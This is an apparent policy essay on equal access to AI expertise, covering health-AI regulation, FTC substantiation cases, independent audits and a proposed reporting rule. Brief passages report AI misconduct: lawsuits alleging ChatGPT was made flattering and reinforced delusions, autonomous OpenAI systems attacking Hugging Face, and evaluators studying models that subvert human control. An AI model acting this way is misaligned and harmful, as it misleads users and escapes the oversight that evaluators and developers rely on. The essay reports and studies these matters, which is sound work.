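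The New Delhi commitments are likely to have the same result. Companies that already publish a lot will be able to point to it, and outsiders won't know what the others have done. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign to have any commitments at all, and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Even a promise to publish the scores from language testing would be an improvement, and it wouldn't need a treaty.

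### One health assistant under all these rules

If OpenAI offered ChatGPT's health features in Europe as well as the United States, they would be an example of how an assistant can avoid nearly all of these requirements.

Most of the European duties would depend on whether the product is a medical device. Regulators decide this from its intended purpose, which they judge by what the maker says about it, including in advertising. OpenAI says that the features aren't for diagnosis or treatment. If regulators accept this, the product isn't a medical device and can't be classed as high-risk on that basis.

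Annex III might still apply, because it includes systems for triaging emergency patients. OpenAI has promoted how accurately its models send people to emergency care, and telling someone at home to go to the hospital is a kind of triage. But Annex III lists triage systems alongside software for classifying emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, which suggests that lawmakers had emergency services in mind. Even if a court read the entry more broadly, the duty would not begin until December 2027.

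The result is similar in the United States, where the FDA also looks at a product's intended use and can consider a company's public statements. Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, but only software for healthcare professionals. A product that diagnosed patients directly wouldn't qualify, so OpenAI's disclaimer matters here too. The OpenAI executive's remark that the models reason "better than clinician level" doesn't help the company's case, although a general boast about reasoning isn't an offer to diagnose.

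HTI-1 doesn't cover ChatGPT because it isn't certified record software, even though users can connect their medical records to it. Section 1557 covers OpenAI only if the company receives federal money for a health program. Colorado's 2024 law would probably have exempted ChatGPT as a chatbot that answers questions. SB 53 requires OpenAI to list the supported languages, and in New Delhi the company promised to test more of them.

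A different setting would change much of this. If a hospital offered patients the same assistant through its own website and used it to support decisions about their care, section 1557 would apply to the hospital. If a record vendor had built it into certified software to recommend treatments, HTI-1 would have required the 31 facts until the end of this December. If OpenAI marketed it for diagnosing chest pain, the FDA could demand evidence before it went on sale, and reviewers would probably want results for women and older patients.

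So people who already have a hospital or a doctor get more protection. A person who lives far from a hospital and asks ChatGPT at home gets the least protection, although the argument that AI equalizes access is largely about people like her. She can still rely on consumer law, which applies to misleading claims whether or not a product is a medical device.

### Whether the rules should be lighter or stricter

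The case for lighter rules begins with cost. The Department of Health and Human Services estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 criteria and revises seven others, so it doesn't show what the 31 facts cost.

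ONC also argued that the facts did little good. It found that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, and it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility in its proposal, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal, and Nonalgorithmic reports that some said the people who actually read the facts were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the facts to a nutrition label.

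A better argument is that the rules can't keep pace. Europe's rules depend on standards that don't yet exist, so companies can't be sure how to comply. Models also change faster than the rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026, and a long file on one would have been out of date before a regulator finished reading it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed the requirements without fixing this. On that view, companies still face the same burden, and users get nothing from the rules during the delay.

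Both sides could object that the legal categories don't fit. The AI Act sorts systems by purpose, but people use the same general assistant for health, law and homework. American nondiscrimination law covers traits such as race, sex and disability, but some of the largest gaps in tests of assistants involved schooling and fluency in English. National origin partly covers language, but none of these rules mentions schooling, so a company could comply with all of them without testing whether its assistant serves people who left school early.

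The main argument for stricter rules is that outsiders rarely get such figures otherwise. Medicare is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures come from government records that became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued for them. The figures cover all patients together, so they don't show whether the AI was wrong more often about some groups.

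Most objections to the present rules concern long documents, late standards and badly chosen categories. These objections are much weaker against a duty to publish a few scores that a developer has already calculated, such as Anthropic's scores for each language. Tests by schooling or dialect would cost more because companies would have to design them and recruit people, so a regulator would have to show that the results of those tests were worth the money.

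## How consumer law treats claims that lack evidence

American consumer law requires a company that makes a factual claim about its product to already have evidence for the claim, which lawyers call substantiation. A company that claims its assistant performs equally well for different groups without having measured this can therefore break the law, even if the claim turns out to be true. The law doesn't otherwise require companies to measure how well their assistants serve different groups.

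### How the rule works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out how it decides whether a claim is misleading. In a second statement, the FTC (1984) explained what evidence it expects a seller to have.

The rule covers objective claims, which according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) generally concern something measurable or otherwise verifiable. The FTC usually ignores puffery, meaning exaggerated praise that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, but whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase made other grossly exaggerated claims in the same advertising more believable.

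The FTC also tends not to challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. But it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people rely on experts. Its statement on deception has no separate rule for predictions. "AI will one day give everyone a doctor" is an aspiration, because it can't be false yet. "Our tutor will raise your child's grades" is also about the future, but a parent could reasonably assume that the company has seen the tutor work for other children.

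The next step is to decide how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. A seller isn't responsible for foolish misreadings, such as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority reads it that way. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim. So if an advertisement offers an assistant to people without a doctor, the FTC should read it as those people would.

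The claim must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material.

The FTC requires a seller to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before making it. A company that says "studies show" must have the studies. If a claim doesn't mention any particular evidence, the FTC decides how much is needed by weighing six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. Suppose a company claims that its assistant gives equally good medical advice in every language. Bad advice could do serious harm and a translated exam is cheap, so the FTC could reasonably demand tests. Testing whether the advice is equally good for people with little schooling would cost more, which might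 lower the standard somewhat.

A company that gathers evidence only after making a claim has still broken the law, though the FTC may consider that evidence when deciding whether to sue or how strict an order should be. The company doesn't have to publish its evidence. The FTC asks for it privately and rarely announces an investigation before it ends, so users usually can't tell whether anyone has checked a claim.

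The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets courts and regulators demand evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company can't supply enough. In Britain, the advertising code requires companies to hold documentary evidence before they publish a claim that consumers are likely to regard as objective. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

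### Three cases about AI products

The closest precedent is the FTC's case against IntelliVision, because the company claimed equal performance for different groups. IntelliVision sells face-recognition software that manufacturers build into products such as home security systems. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint*, the company claimed on its website that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" because it was trained on "millions of faces."

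The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the claim about bias. The company had submitted its software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's published results showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and used technology to create variants of those images.

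IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Decision and Order*, it pays nothing, but for 20 years it can't claim that its face recognition is accurate or unbiased without competent and reliable tests. It must keep records of those tests, including anything that contradicts the results. The order doesn't require the software to work equally well for everyone, so IntelliVision could comply by dropping the claim and leaving the gap in performance as it is.

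Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, explained his vote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He declined to define "bias", since unequal error rates are only one possible definition. But IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, so in his view it had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. By the same reasoning, a company that says its assistant "serves everyone equally well" would need evidence for every reasonable interpretation of that claim.

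The FTC's case against DoNotPay concerned a promise to replace a professional. DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for what it called "the world's first robot lawyer," which ran partly on ChatGPT. It said the service could write "ironclad" demand letters and noted that hiring a lawyer can be expensive. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check its quality. When a user wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident and then produced a half-page letter. The company's website also displayed a glowing quotation attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young people's writing.

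DoNotPay also settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order* required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, the company can't say that a product performs like a professional unless it has evidence that meets the standards of the relevant field. The order's definition of professional services includes medicine and teaching as well as law. It binds only DoNotPay, but it is a good guide to what the FTC might expect from a company that compares its assistant with a doctor or tutor. The case didn't concern gaps between groups of users, because DoNotPay hadn't tested most of its legal features for any group.

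Pieces Technologies, which makes software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate," meaning a rate of serious invented statements, of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate." A rate that low is hard to establish. If it refers to summaries, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

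The Texas attorney general's September 2024 settlement with the AI company Pieces involved no payment, according to Healthcare Dive. For five years, when Pieces advertises a measure of its products' output, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it reported its rate accurately.

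### How enforcement has changed

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the FTC now considered the alleged conduct lawful and thought the order burdened innovation without helping consumers. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of all the agency's final orders. Ferguson, who had dissented from the original Rytr order, was by then the FTC's chairman.

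The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with a tool, whereas IntelliVision and DoNotPay had made claims about their own products. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the FTC's statement that it will still pursue companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI." Withdrawing the Rytr order therefore doesn't weaken the substantiation rule, although the same review covers the orders against IntelliVision and DoNotPay.

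In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It warned that companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

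Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticizes the proposal for treating general marketing that calls an assistant helpful as a promise of accuracy. If the FTC did read marketing that way, it could also treat some equal-access slogans as factual claims. But the proposal might deter companies from changing a model to treat groups more equally, if they feared the FTC would call this steering. A company correcting wrong answers in Spanish would have little reason for that fear, since the correction makes the model more accurate.

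On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, following Florida, which had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the assistant then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. The eight states say this violated their consumer-protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

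These suits concern safety more than unequal performance. They allege that ChatGPT harmed children, not that it answered their questions less accurately than adults'. But Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is "safe." That word is fairly general, and if a court treats it as a factual claim, companies may find it harder to dismiss a phrase such as "expert help for everyone" as puffery. The states could also win far more than the FTC got from DoNotPay, since a similar approach won $942 million from Meta.

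### Three statements under the rule

The slogan "We democratize expertise" would be very hard to test in court because it specifies no measure of quality or group of users. A judge would probably call it an aspiration. If a judge did find a factual claim in it, the most likely one is that more people can now get help, which a company could support with the number of its users. The slogan becomes riskier next to a specific claim, such as "the same advice a doctor would give you," because the FTC looks at the impression the whole advertisement makes. This law doesn't apply when a government promises to democratize AI, because the government isn't selling a product.

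The claim "better than clinicians" can be tested, and the DoNotPay order shows the kind of evidence the FTC wants for such a comparison. Deciding what the company must compare is difficult because an executive may mean that the model reasons better about written cases, while a listener may think that ChatGPT will give her better advice than her doctor. If both interpretations are reasonable, the company needs evidence for both. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT's written answers with physicians' would support a claim about written answers, but not one about what happens to patients.

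OpenAI could defend its executive's remark in July by pointing out that she made it to reporters, not in an advertisement, and that a colleague then qualified it. But the company's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment may not help much. The makers of Listerine said that it didn't absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the disclaimer didn't correct the false impression. An executive in charge of health products may also sound like an expert, which would make it harder to present the remark as opinion.

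A company could make an unqualified claim about its assistant while knowing that it does badly for some group. In 1965 the FTC considered a similar limitation in a remedy for tiredness sold by J.B. Williams, which worked only in the small minority of cases caused by iron deficiency, and found that the limitation was material. The case against an assistant that works for most people but fails Somali speakers would be weaker, because most buyers get what they expected. It would be stronger if the company had advertised to Somali speakers.

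"Works consistently across languages" is the easiest of the three to test, because anyone can give a model the same questions in two languages and compare the scores. Anthropic's former claim of "consistent relative performance" came close to this wording. A reader could reasonably take it to mean that scores were roughly equal across languages, which wasn't true of the smallest model in Yoruba. But Anthropic made the claim to software developers and printed the scores with it. Selling to businesses is no defense in itself, as IntelliVision and Pieces both found, but the same claim would be much harder to defend in an advertisement that was aimed at Yoruba speakers and left out the scores.

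### Does the rule reward vague claims?

One objection is that this law punishes companies for being specific. Anthropic gave developers a claim that they could check, while a court could hardly test another company's promise of "expertise for all". A cautious lawyer would recommend the slogan, and users would learn less. Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* similarly argues that advertisements about the health benefits of cereal set off a competition that taught the public about nutrition, and that little harm would have followed if the claims had been wrong. Demanding too much proof can prevent such gains. The argument is weaker for medical advice, where a false claim can lead someone to stay at home with a blood clot.

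Under Ferguson's position on IntelliVision, an undefined word is riskier than a defined one, which answers part of the objection. The claim of "zero gender or racial bias" gave an amount without defining bias, and that vagueness counted against the seller. Companies can also avoid liability by having evidence for specific claims. A developer that advertises its exact score in each language, with tests to prove it, faces less legal risk than one that writes "consistent."

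The assumption that ordinary people discount slogans such as "expert help for everyone" is untested, but a survey could test it. The FTC accepts surveys as evidence of what consumers take a claim to mean, so it could ask people without a doctor what they understand by the phrase. If a significant minority think the answers are as good for them as for anyone else, the company would need evidence that they are.

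None of these replies helps when a company says nothing about quality. Under the FTC's statement on deception, an omission isn't always deceptive, even if consumers would benefit from the missing information. The FTC has gone further at least once, for home insulation. Buyers had no standard way to compare products, so the FTC prescribed a test of how well insulation works and required sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. It justified the requirement by arguing that the lack of a standard test was unfair to buyers, so it didn't have to show that any seller had deceived them. People choosing an AI assistant have much the same problem, although the quality of advice in a language such as Yoruba is harder to measure than heat loss.

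## What independent audits can establish

Outsiders can often test a company's product themselves instead of waiting for the company to publish results by group. An independent audit is a test of a system by people its developer neither employs nor controls. The best-known such audit compared results across groups of people, and a follow-up study checked how the companies responded.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

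*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

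The people in the portraits had similar poses and expressions, so these probably don't explain the gap. Skin type overlapped heavily with continent (only 3% of the Europeans had darker skin), so a difference in quality between African and European portraits could have contributed to it. But South Africa's parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members, so the two groups could be compared within one country.

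Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the three companies' programs again in August 2018, along with those of Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. These are the percentages of darker-skinned women each program got wrong:

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
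| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, probably in part because of the publicity. Amazon was not in that audit, and its program misclassified the gender of about 85 of the 271 darker-skinned women in the photographs, compared with about four for Microsoft's, which had been audited. Amazon had the money and engineers to do better.

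But the first audit hadn't tested Amazon or Kairos, so their error rates may have been falling too. IBM, which the first audit had named, ended up closer to Kairos than to Microsoft. Buolamwini and Gebru had also offered their photographs for download, so a company could have tuned its program to those faces. The follow-up is good evidence that companies can fix a gap quickly once someone has publicly measured it, but it can't show how much of the improvement the publicity caused.

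### Why assistants are harder to audit

An AI assistant can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded several chatbots' responses to 22 questions by hand, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged whether the answers were factual, transparent about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent, and balanced on civic matters.

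Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

Asking the same question every day catches errors that a single test can miss. If an assistant has a 30% chance of getting a question wrong each day, and the errors are independent, someone who asks once has a 70% chance of not seeing an error. Someone who asks on ten days has about a 3% chance.

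Repeating the same questions doesn't make up for having too few of them, though. If a model's accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 22 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points as an estimate of its accuracy on questions of that kind, however many days the test lasts.

Developers can change a product without telling anyone. If an answer improves between two tests, the cause may be a new model, a corrected web page or chance, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Two people who type the same words may also get different answers because of the assistant's memory or their location. An auditor with a new account is testing an assistant without the stored information it would have about a regular user.

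Outsiders have the most trouble finding out who uses an assistant and what those users ask. An auditor who wants to know how well ChatGPT serves people in hospital deserts has to guess which questions they send.

Full Fact found that several models presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, although some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This matters for equal access, even though none of Full Fact's five criteria compares groups of users. If a model gives everyone the English rules, its answer is right for the roughly 84% of the UK's population who live in England and wrong for the rest. A controlled test would show no gap, because the answer doesn't depend on who asks. An auditor could find the gap by marking each answer four times, once for a user in each nation.

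The Institute for Strategic Dialogue scored English and Spanish answers separately in its audit of AI answers about elections. The audit shows that outsiders can measure a performance gap between groups of users in current models without a developer's help, at least when the groups are easy to define.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an auditor can examine | What the auditor misses |
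|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | The real product, including memory, web search and location | How real members of a group write and what they ask |
| Programming interfaces | Thousands of repeatable comparisons on a specified model | The settings and features of the consumer app |
| Donated conversations | What people in known groups asked and what the assistant told them | People who won't share their chats |
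| Inside access | Live traffic, internal tests and monitoring | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Programming interfaces, which let software send questions directly to a model, are the cheapest option, but auditors must choose the right settings. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. It tests capabilities at maximum effort. An auditor who used the capability-test settings would measure answers that most people never get.

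People can export their chat histories and donate them to researchers. Donors can also state their age, schooling and first language, so auditors don't have to guess them. But one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so they are less informative than the same number from different people. Telling 80% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,090 independent answers per group. If each donor supplies 20 answers, that would take 55 donors per group if all the answers were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same donor, it takes about 160.

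Donated chats also don't show what the assistant would have told someone else who asked the same thing. If the donors agree, researchers could find out by sending the messages to the model again with different cues about who is asking.

Ordinary users can also do some of the testing. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which everyday users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that arise only in a particular setting. For example, a tenant in Glasgow may notice that an answer describes English rather than Scottish law, an error that an engineer in California would miss. But searching for failures doesn't show how common they are. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce its findings.

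Establishing a benefit requires a comparison group, as in the trials in Britain, Nigeria and Kenya, so none of these kinds of access is enough.

### Inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given "employee-like access" to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require the team to remove some sensitive findings. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four "embedded assessors," including METR.

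An equal-access audit would need these evaluators to look at how well the models serve different users. Their published assignments concern other subjects:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks involved in building its models |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing and attacking models, their alignment and their safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control |
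| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in its largest reinforcement-learning run, and monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well its own alignment tests work |

Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends. None of the six descriptions mentions answer quality for different groups. Accenture's assignment is broad enough to include it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests that embedded evaluators can give the public a more informed account of AI's benefits as well as its risks. Testing whether people with little schooling get equally good answers would fit that description well, but so far such a test is only a possibility.

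The evaluators had good reasons to start with problems other than equal access. OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Equal access concerns the finished product, which outsiders can already test. However, they lack the user traffic, which an embedded evaluator could sort by group.

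Critics have questioned whether the new arrangements serve even their own purposes. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, but Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week project offers nothing comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI hadn't kept Altman's promise.

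Restrictions on publishing can leave readers unable to check an evaluator's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Apollo's evaluators can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can disclose that it declined.

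These restrictions would be less of a problem for an audit of performance by user group, because its results reveal few trade secrets. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public doesn't use those models.

Independence is a problem for any audit. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI has to approve its staff. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. The chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that independent auditors can't be embedded in the companies they examine, according to Full Fact.

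An auditor also needs the right expertise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. People who are good at detecting deception in models may not know tenancy law or speak Yoruba, so an audit of whether AI equalizes access to expertise would probably need different people.

### Testing without permission

Researchers working without a company's cooperation have to use its product as customers do, under the same terms of service. A controlled test may need hundreds of accounts with invented names and a program that sends the questions. Terms for consumer apps commonly forbid collecting answers automatically, and a company can close the accounts of anyone who breaks these terms, perhaps halfway through a study.

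Breaking such terms of service is probably not a crime in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that researchers would not violate the main federal anti-hacking law by using fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination. But companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, and a university's lawyers may advise against a project for either reason.

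Bhatia and colleagues describe a growing campaign for companies to protect good-faith research, much as many software companies protect people who look for security flaws. A promise not to sue would remove the legal threat, but researchers would also need a promise that the company won't close their accounts, or that it will reopen them quickly on appeal. Some companies run programs that give researchers access, but Bhatia and colleagues point out that these programs let a company choose who evaluates it. The company may turn away a researcher who has just published an embarrassing result.

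Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data that a very large online platform or search engine wouldn't volunteer. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, which can include discrimination or harm to public health. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

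This could solve the problem of unseen traffic, but only for an assistant that the European Commission has designated as very large, or that is part of such a service. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can object that a request would endanger trade secrets or security, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Researchers could reasonably ask for error rates by language or region, but few companies could break them down by education, because they don't know how much schooling their users have had.

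### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to worry about privacy, because health conversations contain names, illnesses and facts about relatives who never agreed to take part. To protect privacy, the auditor could write the analysis and the company could run it on its own machines, sharing only the totals. OpenAI's study of users' names already worked much like this. The auditor would still need a way to check that the company had run the analysis on the right conversations, and would have to leave out groups so small that a total could identify someone.

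Security is another concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that a company can't easily distinguish a researcher's automated accounts from an attacker's. A promise to protect researchers could therefore shelter people posing as researchers. But an equal-access audit mostly consists of ordinary questions about symptoms or rent, which don't require bypassing safeguards. Auditors could register their accounts with the company in advance, but the company could then give those accounts better answers. An auditor should therefore keep some accounts unregistered and compare the answers the two sets receive.

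Developers may also fear misleading tests, since an auditor might use an outdated model or the wrong settings, or rely on a single signal of users' race. The usual remedy is to let the company see a draft and point out errors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. An auditor can accept such corrections without giving the company a veto.

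If an auditor publishes the questions and answers, a developer can check the results but can also train on the questions, as the face-recognition companies could have done with the portraits. The auditor can instead publish half of the questions and keep the rest secret. If a model's score in Igbo later rises by 15 points on the published half and only 3 on the secret half, most of the 15-point gain is probably specific to the published questions.

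## What a workable reporting requirement would contain

An auditor can measure how well an assistant serves rural users, but can't tell whether it "closes gaps" until someone defines the phrase. One remedy is to require anyone who makes an equal-access claim about a group to publish evidence about that group. Researchers, health organizations and campaigners have already proposed most parts of this rule, but none has proposed that making the claim should trigger the requirement, so the combination is new and untested. The nearest precedent is the FTC's disclosure rule for home insulation.

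### Proposals to build on

The World Health Organization's guidance on general-purpose AI models in health goes furthest. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, the guidance recommends that governments require independent audits of any model in large-scale use. Auditors would publish outcomes separately by user type, such as age, race or disability. The requirement would depend on how many people use a model, regardless of what its developer claims about it.

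The Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, already has a draft card on which developers report a product's usefulness, fairness and safety (CHAI, 2024). For each, the developer gives the goal of the measure, the result, an interpretation and the test data. For fairness, the developer must also explain which groups it considered, which it didn't, and why. The card is for products with a particular health use, so a general model such as GPT-5.5 wouldn't need one, though ChatGPT's health features might.

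The card is voluntary, and CHAI's *Applied Model Card* still calls it a draft. The California Attorney General wrote in February that CHAI had deployed the card in 36 health systems. That is probably a misreading of CHAI's list of 36 supporters of its public registry, which includes software vendors and a consulting firm.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments in which some people get an AI tool and others don't, recommends that researchers be able to state a result in one sentence. That sentence should give the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the alternative it was compared with, the change in outcome with its confidence interval, and the period, and should say that any broader claim needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this format usually goes beyond what the study found.

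Two other proposals fill smaller gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) contains the VERSIO-AI checklist, which lists what researchers should disclose so that readers can tell exactly which model was tested and in what configuration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that reports include baselines, guidance on valid and invalid interpretations, and any unresolved disputes about what the results mean.

A claim-linked report could combine these in eight entries:

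| Entry | What the claimant publishes | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact words, and which meaning of equal access they carry | None |
| Population | Who the claim names, how testers identified them, who is missing | CHAI |
| Comparison | What these people would otherwise use, and results for another group | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
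| Measure | Each group's result on an outcome that fits the claim | UN Innovation Network |
| Sample | The number of people in each group, and a confidence interval | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
| Version | Model, settings and product features | *Frontier Lag* |
| Retest date | When the claimant must test again or drop the claim | Bhatia and colleagues, for regular publication only |
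| Verifier | Who checked the result, and who paid them | CHAI, for the outside tester only |

### How the entries would work

In the first entry, the claimant would choose among the five meanings of equal access, from availability to a narrower gap. That choice would determine much of what the claimant has to report. A company that chooses "people use it" would have to report only usage rates, and readers could see that it has claimed nothing about quality.

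The comparison has become harder to run because people in the control group may use AI anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this "contamination" and lists it among the threats to a trial. If an assistant raises success by 20 points and a quarter of the control group uses it, the trial will find a benefit of only 15 points. The claimant should therefore report how many people in the control group used AI.

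A badly chosen measure can hide a gap. The California Attorney General describes a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for intensive support. The tool treated high healthcare costs as a sign of great medical need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower, and the tool underestimated how ill they were. Someone who checked only its cost predictions might have found nothing wrong. Using the number of messages or satisfied users as evidence of good advice carries a similar risk.

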